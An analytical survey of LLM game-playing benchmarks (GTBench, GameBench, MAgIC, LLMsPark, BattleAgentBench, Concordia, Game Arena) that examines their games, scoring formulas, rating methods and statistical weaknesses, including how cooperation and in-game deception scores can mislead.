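The levels describe a benchmark's opponents, so the same game can appear at several levels. Chess against a program with fixed settings counts as play against a fixed opponent, while chess between two language models counts as a single game between models. The order of the levels is only approximate. A single round of negotiation involves communication but no repetition, and it may not demand more of an agent than fifty rounds without communication against an opponent with a good memory.

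Recent work covers the upper levels more deliberately. *SOM* (2026) studies how LLM agents can model their opponents. The agent tries to maximise its total reward across many episodes against opponents whose strategies include fixed, rule-based and adaptive ones, so an agent that relies on one way of playing should be at a disadvantage. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* covers communication with a Werewolf leaderboard dated January 22, 2026. The models play in teams, and Google reports that they can spot contradictions between what a player says in public and how that player votes.

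### The case for fixed opponents

Fixed opponents can still be a good choice. A script's play does not change over time, so researchers can test a new model under the same conditions as earlier ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the opponent, this is possible only as long as OpenAI offers the same version. Every model also faces the same opponent, whereas in a tournament, as in GTBench and GameBench, a model's result depends on which other players enter. A script also costs almost nothing to run, while a language model opponent needs its own call for every move.

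But a fixed opponent can rank models in the wrong order for other purposes. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a model that always plays paper averages 0.3 points a round against the fixed opponent, while a model that mixes its throws equally averages 0. The order is reversed against an opponent that adapts. A fixed opponent also stops being informative once models have learned to beat it. One version of GPT-4 reached 98% of the human score in SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors in 2023. If the script is public, developers can also train a model against it directly.

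A benchmark can avoid some of these problems and keep the advantages by drawing its scripts from a larger set and hiding which one the model is facing. It can also include scripts that adapt, since adapting doesn't require a language model. The counting program described above would take a few lines of code, use almost no compute and behave the same way every time. From the second round on, it would beat a model that always plays paper.

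## Contests between models: GTBench and GameBench

A model's result depends on its opponents, and GTBench and GameBench handle this differently. Duan and colleagues mostly measured the models in GTBench against a few common opponents. Costarelli and colleagues matched GameBench's players in many pairings and then estimated one strength score for each player.

### GTBench's ten games

Duan and colleagues wanted games with strict rules and little story, because in conversation and role-playing games a model may succeed through fluent language without reasoning well. They sort the ten games by whether players have complete information, whether the game involves chance, and whether players move in turn or at the same time.

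| Game | What the players do | Information | Chance | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Get three marks in a row | Complete | Deterministic | In turn |
| Connect-4 | Drop discs to get four in a row | Complete | Deterministic | In turn |
| Breakthrough | Reach the opponent's home row, on a board of 3 by 8 squares | Complete | Deterministic | In turn |
| Nim | Take matches from four piles and avoid taking the last one | Complete | Deterministic | In turn |
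| Pig | Roll a die for points, but lose the turn's points on a 1 | Complete | Probabilistic | In turn |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Stay silent or testify, over several rounds | Complete | Deterministic | Simultaneous |
| Kuhn poker | Bet or pass with one card from a deck of three | Incomplete | Probabilistic | In turn |
| Liar's dice | Bid on two dice, only one of them visible, or call a bluff | Incomplete | Probabilistic | In turn |
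| Blind auction | Submit one sealed bid | Incomplete | Probabilistic | Simultaneous |
| Negotiation | Divide fruit and vegetables that each side values differently | Incomplete | Probabilistic | In turn |

An appendix to the paper defines games with simultaneous moves as "static" and games with alternating moves as "dynamic". The main table reverses these labels, so readers using the classification should check each game's rules.

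The main conventional opponent is Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating how the game might continue. It runs 1,000 simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is replaced by tit-for-tat, which stays silent in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A random player serves as a sanity check. When models play each other, GPT-3.5-turbo is the common opponent.

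Each pairing plays 50 matches, and each side goes first in 25 of them. Matches with an illegal move don't count, which makes models that often make such moves look better than they are. CodeLlama-34B, for example, completed only 58% of its Breakthrough matches when prompted to think first.

Duan and colleagues prompted models in four ways: to answer directly, to reason step by step (chain of thought), to reason five times and take a majority vote, and to generate several lines of thought and choose among them (tree of thought).

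### The relative-advantage score

The score compares what the model earned over all matches, S_model, with what its opponent earned, S_opponent:

relative advantage = (S_model − S_opponent) / (S_model + S_opponent)

In a zero-sum game, a win earns 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Suppose a model wins 28 matches of Connect-4, draws 4 and loses 18. It has 30 points and its opponent has 20, so its relative advantage is 10/50 = 0.2. Relative advantage ranges from −1, if the model loses every match, to 1, if it wins every match.

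In the other games S is the total reward, so the formula can give a model a lower score for a better result. A negotiator who gets 6 while the other side gets 4 scores 0.2. If both sides find a better deal and get 10 each, the score drops to 0. The formula measures how a model did relative to its partner, which in a mixed-motive game can be quite different from how well it did overall.

### Board games and games of chance

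All the models did well against the random player. Every model scored −1 against tree search in the four deterministic board games, whatever the prompting method. In most of the other games, the models scored close to 0 against the conventional opponents, and GPT-4 beat tree search at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues conclude that language models fail in deterministic games with complete information but are competitive in probabilistic ones.

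The first half of that conclusion is solid for the models of the time, but the second half is weaker because several of these games would produce scores near 0 even if the model played badly. Tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of its opponent and never finishes behind by more than one round's gain, so over a long match the relative advantage will be close to 0 almost regardless of how the model plays. In Pig, luck with the dice narrows the gap between good and bad players' results.

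Kuhn poker has a different problem, which is that the paper's rule for zero-sum games counts hands won and ignores the number of chips at stake. Folding is always a loss, and losing after a call scores no worse, so a player who never folds can outscore one who plays properly for chips. This may partly explain GPT-4's lead over tree search.

The results for Liar's dice fit the same pattern, with the models losing when chance had less influence. The game is probabilistic, but the models scored close to −1. Duan and colleagues explain that with only two dice there is little randomness, which makes the game resemble one with complete information.

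The contrast also mostly disappears when the opponent is another language model. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 averaged 0.09 in the deterministic games, 0.15 in the probabilistic ones and 0.13 overall. Llama-3-70B averaged 0.04, CodeLlama-34B −0.01 and Llama-2-70B −0.20. CodeLlama outscored Llama-2 with half as many parameters, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence that training on code helps.

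Prompting models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their results. It left GPT-4's average score unchanged at 0.13, raised Llama-3-70B's from 0.04 to 0.07 and lowered CodeLlama-34B's from −0.01 to −0.09.

### Regret and errors

GTBench measures regret as well as who won. Regret normally means the expected payoff lost by choosing an action instead of the best one available, but Duan and colleagues calculate it with hindsight, for two games.

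In the auction, suppose the item is worth 10 to the model and the opponent bids 4, so the cheapest winning bid is 5. If the model bids 8, it overpays by 3, so its regret is 3. If it bids 3, it misses a profit of 5, so its regret is 5. As printed, the formula also assigns a regret of 5 to the perfect bid of 5, which must be a mistake. GPT-4 had lower regret than the other models in the auction. However, a bidder can't see the other bid, so a sensible bid can still have high regret.

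In the prisoner's dilemma, testifying always has a regret of 0. Silence has a regret of 1 if the partner testifies and 2 if the partner stays silent, although by the prison terms in the models' prompt, it should be 1 in both cases. GPT-4 did worse than CodeLlama-34B on this measure because it stayed silent more often.

That is arguably not a mistake when the game repeats. In GTBench's version, two silent players serve one year each, two who testify serve two years each, and a player who testifies against a silent partner goes free. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always stays silent serves 10 years. A player who always testifies goes free once and then serves two years in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 18, even though their regret is 0 in every round.

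The error analysis is more useful. Duan and colleagues examined 157 turns that GPT-4 played against conventional opponents, using step-by-step reasoning, and sorted the mistakes by hand:

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 45.1% | The plan was reasonable but the move didn't carry it out |
| Endgame misdetection | 33.3% | The model missed an immediate win or loss |
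| Overconfidence | 15.7% | It ignored a risk while pursuing a larger gain |
| Misinterpretation | 9.8% | It misread the position |
| Calculation error | 9.8% | It got the arithmetic wrong |

The shares add up to 114%, so some cases must involve more than one type of error. They are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests the base was 51 faulty turns rather than all 157. In one tic-tac-toe game, the opponent had two marks in the middle column with the third square free, but GPT-4 played elsewhere while planning its own next move. Someone who knows only that GPT-4 lost can't tell whether it failed to block or planned badly.

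### GameBench's nine games

To limit what models could already know, Costarelli and colleagues left out any game with a published strategy guide or an online forum devoted to improving at it. Together, the nine games they chose cover six kinds of reasoning.

| Game | What the players do | Reasoning it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| *Air, Land, Sea* | Play cards to control two of three theatres of war | Abstract strategy |
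| *Arctic Scavengers* | Gather resources and build the largest tribe | Abstract strategy, chance, hidden information |
| *Are You the Traitor?* | Talk to find out who has which secret role | Hidden information, language, social deduction, cooperation |
| *Codenames* | Give one-word clues that lead a teammate to the right words | Abstract strategy, language, cooperation |
| *Hive* | Surround the opponent's queen bee with tiles | Abstract strategy |
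| *Pit* | Trade cards to corner the market in one commodity | Language |
| *Santorini* | Move pawns and build towers to reach the third level | Abstract strategy |
| *Two Rooms and a Boom* | Swap hostages to bring two key players together or keep them apart | Chance, hidden information, language, social deduction, cooperation |
| *Sea Battle* | Steer and fire ships in teams of three | Abstract strategy, chance, cooperation |

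Some of these labels are debatable. For example, *Air, Land, Sea* isn't labelled as a game of hidden information, although its players hold cards that the opponent can't see and can play them face down. The selection of games reduces prior knowledge but doesn't eliminate it, since GPT-4 could already give their rules when asked.

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper mostly calls the second model GPT-3, but the conference abstract by Costarelli and colleagues makes clear that it was GPT-3.5. Both played with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 also played with Reasoning via Planning. In this method, the model predicts the available moves, the other players' replies and the resulting positions, and a program searches through these predictions. The search went to a depth of two. GPT-3.5 did not use this method because it refused to make the predictions.

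The other two players were a program that moved at random and a human. The human was one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for *Codenames*. The human sample is therefore very small, and someone who helped create the benchmark is not a typical player.

### How results become ratings

Costarelli and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player i a rating β_i and predicts

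P(i beats j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1 to every rating doesn't change the predictions. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance. The Elo scale used in chess has the same curve with larger numbers, so a lead of 1 in β equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose A beats B in 20 of 30 matches, and B beats C in 20 of 30. The odds are 2 to 1 in each pairing, so the rating gap in each is ln 2, or 0.69. A and C haven't met, but the gap between them must be 2 ln 2, or 1.39, which means odds of 4 to 1. The rating model therefore predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time.

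If A and C also play 30 matches and A wins only 18, no three ratings can reproduce all the results, so a program looks for the ratings that make the results most likely. With those ratings, each player's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Here the ratings are 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C.

| Pairing | Actual result for the first player | Prediction after the fit |
|---|---|---|
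| A against B | 20 of 30 (67%) | 59% |
| B against C | 20 of 30 (67%) | 59% |
| A against C | 18 of 30 (60%) | 68% |

The order of the three is right, but the prediction for every pairing is off by about eight percentage points. Readers can't see this error on a leaderboard that prints only the ratings.

GTBench calculates its Elo ratings differently. Duan and colleagues start every model at 1,500 and update the ratings after each match, moving 10 points from the loser to the winner if the two were equally rated. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches. Costarelli and colleagues preferred to fit all the results at once because a model, unlike a human chess player, doesn't improve between matches.

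### What GameBench's ratings showed

| Player | Overall rating | Average score per match |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, Reasoning via Planning | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 | 0.31 |

By the formula, the human should beat the best model 83% of the time, and plain GPT-4 should beat the random player only 40% of the time. GPT-4 with planning has the highest average score of any model, but two other models have higher ratings. This is possible because the players didn't all face the same opponents in the same games.

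Costarelli and colleagues attribute plain GPT-4's last place to *Sea Battle*, where they say it lost every match. But their tables give it an average of 0.20 in *Sea Battle* and 0 in *Air, Land, Sea*. The Bradley-Terry model has no best finite rating for a player with no wins, because lowering the rating always improves the fit. GPT-4's rating for *Air, Land, Sea* was −7.38. Taken literally, that rating means GPT-4 would beat the random player about once in 4,700 matches, which no small set of games could establish.

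The human's ratings for individual games deserve even more caution. The researchers told the human not to play *Are You the Traitor?* and *Two Rooms and a Boom*, yet the ratings table lists 1.92 and 1.70 for the human in these games. In *Santorini*, which the human did play, the human's average score was 0.43, below the random player's 0.56.

The large effect of step-by-step reasoning on GPT-4 contrasts with GTBench, where it made no difference to GPT-4's average against GPT-3.5-turbo. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4, different games and different opponents, so each result may be right for its own setting.

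### Cycles and copies

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. This could happen if each model's style worked well against one rival and badly against the other. With ten matches per pairing, every model wins 10 of its 20. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, so the leaderboard doesn't show that A is the best choice to play against B.

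Now suppose someone enters an exact copy of B, and the other models play as before. A gains a second opponent it usually beats, and C gains a second opponent it usually loses to. The new fit puts A 35 Elo points above B and C 35 points below B. A now leads C by 70 points, which predicts that A will win 60% of their games, even though C still beats A 70% of the time.

Real pools of models often contain near-copies, because developers release several versions of one model and researchers enter the same model with different prompts. Three of GameBench's seven players, for example, run on GPT-4.

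One remedy is to look for a set of winners instead of a single ranking. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Feuerriegel, 2026) treats evaluation as a game in which two imaginary players each choose an agent and try to pick the one that people prefer. The winners are the agents that the players choose with positive probability in equilibrium. In the cycle, A, B and C are joint winners, each with a probability of one third. If a copy of B is added, B and the copy share B's third, and A and C keep theirs.

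*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking methods by how quickly each approached a correct ranking as data came in. Averaging the scores worked very well with simulated agents, with Elo close behind, but it was the worst method with data from eight players of 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error in identifying and ordering the top three, where 0 is perfect.

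| Method | Average error on the Atari data |
|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | 0.019 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.033 |
| Maximal lotteries (an equilibrium between agents) | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging (an equilibrium between agents and tasks) | 0.241 |
| Averaging the scores | 0.242 |

Nash averaging did badly because its imaginary task-chooser concentrates on tasks that make agents look weak, and those tasks can be unrepresentative. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is consistently reliable despite its known theoretical flaws.

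Two features of the test limit this conclusion. The Atari ranking treated as correct was the one that disagreed least, on average, with the rankings in the 57 separate games. Soft Condorcet optimisation minimises a smoothed version of that disagreement, which gave it a built-in advantage. The test also assumes that a single correct ranking exists, so a method gets no credit for discovering a cycle.

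### How many matches are enough?

If a model wins 7 of 10 matches, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. GTBench's 50 matches narrow the range, but two equal players who never draw would still finish 32–18 or further apart, a relative advantage of at least 0.28, about one time in fifteen. Differences of a few hundredths between models, even averaged over ten games, are therefore weak evidence that one is better. The 50 matches may also be less informative than 50 independent ones, because Duan and colleagues ran the models with little randomness in their answers, so two models could have played nearly the same game of Connect-4 many times.

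Costarelli and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their ratings by bootstrapping. They drew matches at random from their data, with repeats allowed, and refitted the ratings 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much a rating depends on which matches were in the sample, but bootstrapping can't add opponents or situations missing from the data. The researchers had played the quick games more often, so they gave each match less weight if its game had many matches.

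*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) combines both ideas with a scheduler for a suite of ten games. The scheduler assigns more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain. It saved 61.7% of episodes compared with playing every pairing in full. That figure overstates the savings in the two team games, but the scheduler saved 61.9% in the other eight.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The best-known successor is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match lasted at most four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament. Matches this short are good to watch but are weak evidence of which model is stronger. If the stronger model has a 60% chance of winning each game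 and there are no drawn games, it wins the match just under half the time, the weaker model wins 18% of the time, and the remaining matches end level.

The organisers based the actual ranking on a separate all-play-all contest. Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but the organisers later mentioned more than 40 in a statement quoted by the chess news site Chessdom. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. It also added Werewolf and two-player no-limit poker.

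These ratings show which model is ahead, but a rating of 1,500 on a leaderboard for models may not equal 1,500 in human chess. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The models tested are older than those of late 2026.

*The Token Games* (2026) replaces fixed games with duels in which models set puzzles for each other. Besides an overall rating, it separately estimates each model's skill at solving puzzles and at setting them, so a strong solver that sets easy puzzles doesn't simply look average.

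The newest models appear in a StarCraft contest, where each writes a program, or bot, that plays for it. In the September edition, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write its bot, with practice games during that hour. The 62 entrants were 50 bots by ten models, nine competitive bots by humans and three simple demonstration bots. Each pair of bots played six games, for a total of 11,346. The human-written bots are a useful reference point for comparing editions.

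GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied at the top. By October, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) had moved each model from a shared set of tools to its own developer's coding tool and generally raised the reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra then led clearly, and Claude Opus 5.5 was in a group behind GPT-6.1 Sol. Even GPT-6 Astra's programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. The one-hour limit is tight, so this result is weak evidence of what the model could write in a week.

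### What a win rate cannot show

A win rate doesn't explain why a model won. It may have planned further ahead, or its opponent may have misread the board. In *Codenames*, Costarelli and colleagues suspect that models did well partly because each was paired with a copy of itself, whose thinking was easy to predict. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's *StarCraft* score was how many practice games it had played against the strongest bots. This is worth investigating, but stronger models may simply choose to practise more.

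A win rate also does not show how far both sides were from good play. Two models that lose every game to tree search can split their own matches 70–30, and so can two grandmasters. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so every decisive game between two models contains at least one mistake. GTBench's ratings for the game reflect how often each model benefited from such mistakes. CodeLlama-34B had the highest rating, 1,590, and Llama-3-70B had the lowest, 1,372, although Llama-3-70B led in three of the four other games with ratings.

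Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, criticise benchmarks for relying on such relative results. They test whether a model can work out the next position in a game, which has a definite right answer. They give the model the game's rules in a formal logical language, the current position and each player's move, and a simulator checks every fact in the model's answer. Over 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the position completely right 95.6% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models had to follow several moves in a row.

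These scores don't depend on an opponent. The test measures whether a model understands the rules well enough to plan, but not how well it plays, because a model can correctly predict the result of every move and still choose a bad one.

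## Cooperation, deception and mixed motives: MAgIC and later social benchmarks

Contests between models are mostly zero-sum, so they leave out games in which all the players can gain. In those games, beating the opponent may not be the same as getting a good result, as in GTBench's negotiation game.

The public-good game in *MAgIC* shows the problem in numbers. Three players start with 100 points each and decide over five rounds how many to put into a common pool. The program then multiplies the pool by a factor m and pays it out in equal shares. If the players contribute c_1, c_2 and c_3 in total, the first player finishes with

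100 − c_1 + m × (c_1 + c_2 + c_3) / 3

If m is 2, a player gets back only two thirds of a point for each point contributed, but each of the others also gets two thirds of a point.

| Model contributes | Each other player contributes | Model's final points | Each other player's final points | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Nobody |
| 0 | 100 | 233.3 | 133.3 | Model |
| 100 | 90 | 186.7 | 196.7 | The others |
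| 0 | 10 | 113.3 | 103.3 | Model |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Nobody |

The model loses with 186.7 points in the third row and wins with 113.3 in the fourth. The pool gives everyone the same amount, so two players' scores always differ by exactly as much as their contributions, whatever m is, and the player who contributes least always wins.

### Five games against GPT-4

MAgIC has two social-deduction games and three economic games, all with three players. The model under test takes one role, and GPT-4 takes the others.

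In Chameleon, two players know a secret word and the third, the chameleon, knows only its topic. Each player gives a clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A caught chameleon can still guess the word, so the other two want clues that prove they know it without giving it away. In Undercover, all three have a word, but one player's word is slightly different (such as "mug" instead of "cup"), and nobody knows at first who the odd one out is. When GPT-4 played every role, the chameleon won too often in Chameleon and the majority won too often in Undercover. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated 200 games and picked 20 topics each for the two games that gave both sides a fairer chance.

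The economic games are the public-good game, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and a negotiation in which three airlines split a fixed airport fee. Airlines that use the airport more are supposed to pay more. For up to five rounds, the airlines propose splits and vote on them, and they succeed only if all three vote for the same proposal. Each economic game has 21 set-ups, because the model plays each of the three seats in seven scenarios.

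### Seven measures

| Measure | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Correct votes against the chameleon or undercover player |
| Reasoning | Correct deductions about the others' roles and about what the others believe |
| Deception | Wins in the hidden role, plus wrong guesses of the secret word |
| Self-awareness | Correct identifications of the model's own role |
| Cooperation | Airport negotiations that end in agreement |
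| Coordination | Agreements on a split that the model proposed |
| Rationality | Rounds in which the model betrays the others or contributes least |

The deception formula is

deception = (wins in the hidden role / games in the hidden role) + 0.25 × (wrong word guesses / all word guesses)

A model that wins 24 of its 40 games as chameleon or undercover player scores 0.6 for the first part. If 4 of 10 word guesses are wrong, the second part adds 0.1, for a total of 0.7. The other two formulas are simpler:

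cooperation = negotiations that end in agreement / all negotiations

rationality = (rounds of betrayal / all prisoner's dilemma rounds) + (rounds of lowest contribution / all public-good rounds)

As printed, rationality can reach 2. The published scores all stay below 80%, so they are presumably averages of the two parts.

These measures make it hard to defend the "no" that MAgIC gets for fine-grained capability metrics in the DSGBench table. Each measure has a published rule, and Xu and colleagues report a separate result for every model. Whether the scores capture the abilities they are named after is a question of validity, which also applies to DSGBench's five capability scores.

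### Results, and what the graph method added

| Model | Win rate | Deception | Cooperation | Coordination | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 33.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 53.3 | 75.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.3 | 77.5 | 57.1 | 9.5 | 41.4 |
| Claude 2 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 71.4 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 14.3 | 38.1 |
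| Cohere | 27.3 | 37.5 | 71.4 | 4.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 26.5 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The win rate is an average over seven roles and mixes two kinds of success. A model wins the airport negotiation by reaching an agreement, but wins the other two economic games by finishing ahead of everyone else. GPT-4's win rate is 53.3% in one of the paper's tables and 58.3% in another, and the higher figure would put it above GPT-4-turbo.

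Xu and colleagues also tested a method based on probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. In practice, the method is mostly a structured prompt. Before acting, the model analyzes the game in writing from its own position and from each of the other two players' positions, then chooses an action with all three analyses in its context.

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 37%. That figure compares areas on a radar chart with one axis per measure. Area grows with the square of the scores, so a 17% rise in every score would produce the same figure. The average win rate rose by 6.57 percentage points, rationality by 13.0 and coordination by 12.2. The gains were uneven, and Cohere's cooperation score fell from 71.4 to 42.9.

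Part of the rise in rationality may come from the model simply following instructions. In the public-good game, the method's final prompt includes a reminder that the model's "total investment should be the least to win the game". In the prisoner's dilemma, it includes advice to defect before the others plan to. The comparison would have been fairer if the ordinary agents had received the same advice without the analysis of the other players.

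### Ability, willingness or obedience?

A high cooperation score in the airport game could mean that a model is good at finding a split everyone accepts. It could also mean that the model gives in easily, or that it is following the prompt's instruction to "strive for a successful outcome".

The coordination scores help to separate the first two explanations. The printed formula defines coordination as a share of successful negotiations, but the published scores are all multiples of 1/21, so they seem to be shares of all 21 negotiations. On that reading, Cohere reached agreement 15 times, only once on its own proposal, while GPT-4 reached agreement 10 times, always on its own proposal. Cohere apparently got its higher cooperation score by accepting what the GPT-4 players proposed. The costs suggest something similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which reached more agreements than GPT-4 but paid more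 on average (37.3 against 30.5, apparently as percentages of the fee).

Researchers can test for obedience by changing the instructions while keeping the payoffs the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adding information to the prompt can relatively easily influence how models play economic games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, prompts tell each agent how closely the other agent's answers on a benchmark matched its own, and such signals of similarity can induce cooperation. A model might cooperate because it is suggestible or because it reasons that a similar agent will make the same choice, but either way its cooperation score depends on the prompt.

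According to *Not a Monolith* (2026), earlier comparisons between providers used a provider-specific tool to turn each model's strategy into a program. A model's measured willingness to cooperate therefore depended partly on its coding ability.

A score can be useful even when it is unclear what it measures. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games and found that their behaviour in the games predicted how well teams of them did on scientific tasks. The games were also faster to run than the tasks and used fewer tokens, by median factors of 67 and 38. The predictive result is better evidence for a cooperation score than a plausible name is, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

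The deception score has a similar weakness, because it counts wins in the hidden role and not misleading statements. A model can win because the other players vote badly, or lose despite lying well. GPT-3.5-turbo has the highest score, 77.5, yet in a game that the paper reproduces, it played the undercover role by describing its own word, "hair cut", and lost. With the graph method, it instead gave a clue that fitted the other players' word, which is real deception, but its overall score was lower, at 62.5.

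### When rationality and cooperation conflict

MAgIC measures cooperation in the airport game and rationality in the other two economic games, so it never measures both in the same game. If it did so in the prisoner's dilemma, a model that betrayed in 70% of rounds would score 70% on rationality and 30% on cooperation, and no model could score well on both.

The textbook argument for counting betrayal as rational is backward induction. Everyone knows that the game ends after round five, so players who care only about their own points should betray in every round. But constant betrayal can backfire if the other players retaliate, as GTBench's tit-for-tat program does. In one of MAgIC's examples, three cooperators get 3 points each, three betrayers get 1 each, and anyone who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Under this scoring, if the other two players cooperate until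 someone betrays them and then betray for the rest of the game, a player who always betrays gets 9 points over five rounds, while one who always cooperates gets 15.

| Model's plan | Rounds of betrayal | Model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Betray in every round | 5 of 5 | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 |
| Cooperate four times, then betray | 1 of 5 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 |
| Cooperate in every round | 0 of 5 | 15 |

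The plan with the highest rationality score earns the fewest points. In a real game with this scoring, GPT-3.5-turbo with the graph method won with 15 points, while the other two players scored 10 and 5. If all three had cooperated throughout, each would have scored 15, so the winner gained nothing by its betrayals and the other two ended with 15 fewer points in total.

The averages show the same split. With the graph method, GPT-4 won 76.2% of its prisoner's dilemma games and GPT-3.5-turbo won 52.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo had the higher average score, 11.6 against 10.6. Xu and colleagues note this and explain that everyone's score falls when most players act "rationally".

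The public-good measure can also count a choice as rational when another would earn the model more points. The seven multipliers listed in the paper's analysis run from 1 to 3, but a sample set-up uses 3.5, so each point a player contributes returns about 1.17 points to that player. If the other two players contribute everything, the model gets 350 points by doing the same and 333 by contributing nothing. Yet contributing nothing wins the game and counts as rational.

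Xu and colleagues also found that models didn't invest more when the multiplier rose, and they describe this as insensitivity to the possible payback. But the multiplier is irrelevant to a player trying to win. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning models as becoming free-riders in public-good games, and MAgIC would give those models a high rationality score for free-riding. A benchmark has to tell the model whether to maximise its own points, the group's points or its lead, and then score that goal.

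### Taking the messages away

*BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests cooperation more directly by removing the means to cooperate. The benchmark is a tank game with seven stages. A model first steers one tank to a base, then does so among randomly moving tanks. It then plays with one partner, against one rival, and in teams of two. In the last two stages, rivals can also form temporary alliances. A model that fails the early stages probably can't steer, so a low score in later stages is weak evidence about its teamwork.

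For the three hardest stages, Wang and colleagues ran the game with and without messages between the tanks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 7.2 to 4.9 without messages, which suggests that it used them well. Most of the 11 models did better without messages, and GLM-4-flash rose from 1.0 to 3.0. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o-mini was the only other model that lost points, but the table shows that Llama 3 8B did too. Both scores fell by just 0.3, less than the points for one hit on an enemy tank, and each model played a stage only three or five times, so these drops are less convincing than Claude's. Comparing scores with and without messages deserves wider use.

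### Ratings in a dilemma: LLMsPark

In *LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 15 models, mostly from 2023, play the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, Nim, the dictator game and a word game much like Undercover. The dictator game tests generosity without interdependence, because one player divides some resources and the other has to accept the division.

Like GTBench, the platform updates Elo ratings after each game, but its ratings start at 1,000. The paper mentions cooperation as a factor in its scoring, but the rating formula counts only wins, draws and losses. In the trust game, two players who always cooperate both gain coins and two who always cheat gain nothing, but both games count as draws, so equal ratings don't change.

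In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the player who betrays more often always finishes ahead of the other. GPT-4 had the highest rating in the repeated version, 1,286, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of strategic and trust-building ability. If the formula applies as printed, the rating is better evidence that GPT-4 betrayed its partners more often than they betrayed it. Phoenix-Inst-Chat-7B, a small open model, came first in the single-round version and last in the repeated one. A player who always betrays can't lose to its opponent in a single round, so the model's first place may not reflect the better risk assessment that Chen and colleagues credit it with.

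The paper interprets the dictator game differently, taking ChatGLM2-6B's top ratings as a sign of selfishness and GPT-3.5-turbo's low ratings as a sign of fairness. This is sensible, but it contradicts the paper's general claim that higher scores reflect stronger reasoning.

### Unfamiliar partners: the Concordia contest

A model can look cooperative because it suits one particular set of partners, such as MAgIC's GPT-4 players. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest that deliberately varied the partners. Concordia simulates social situations in text, using a "game master" to decide what happens when characters act. The contest had five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers considering a strike, villages forming an alliance against raiders,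 and a reality show built from classic dilemmas.

Each setting had two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent make up most of the group, and a few characters follow another strategy. This tests whether the agent keeps cooperating when outsiders may exploit it. In visitor mode, the agent joins a group that mostly follows another strategy, and it has to work out the group's customs. For example, an agent that always proposes its own favourite pub could do well among copies of itself but fail as a visitor.

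The 25 competing teams all used the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, and wrote only the code around it, such as memory and prompts. The contest therefore compared agent designs, while MAgIC compares language models against fixed opponents. Because the contest tested only one small model, its results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

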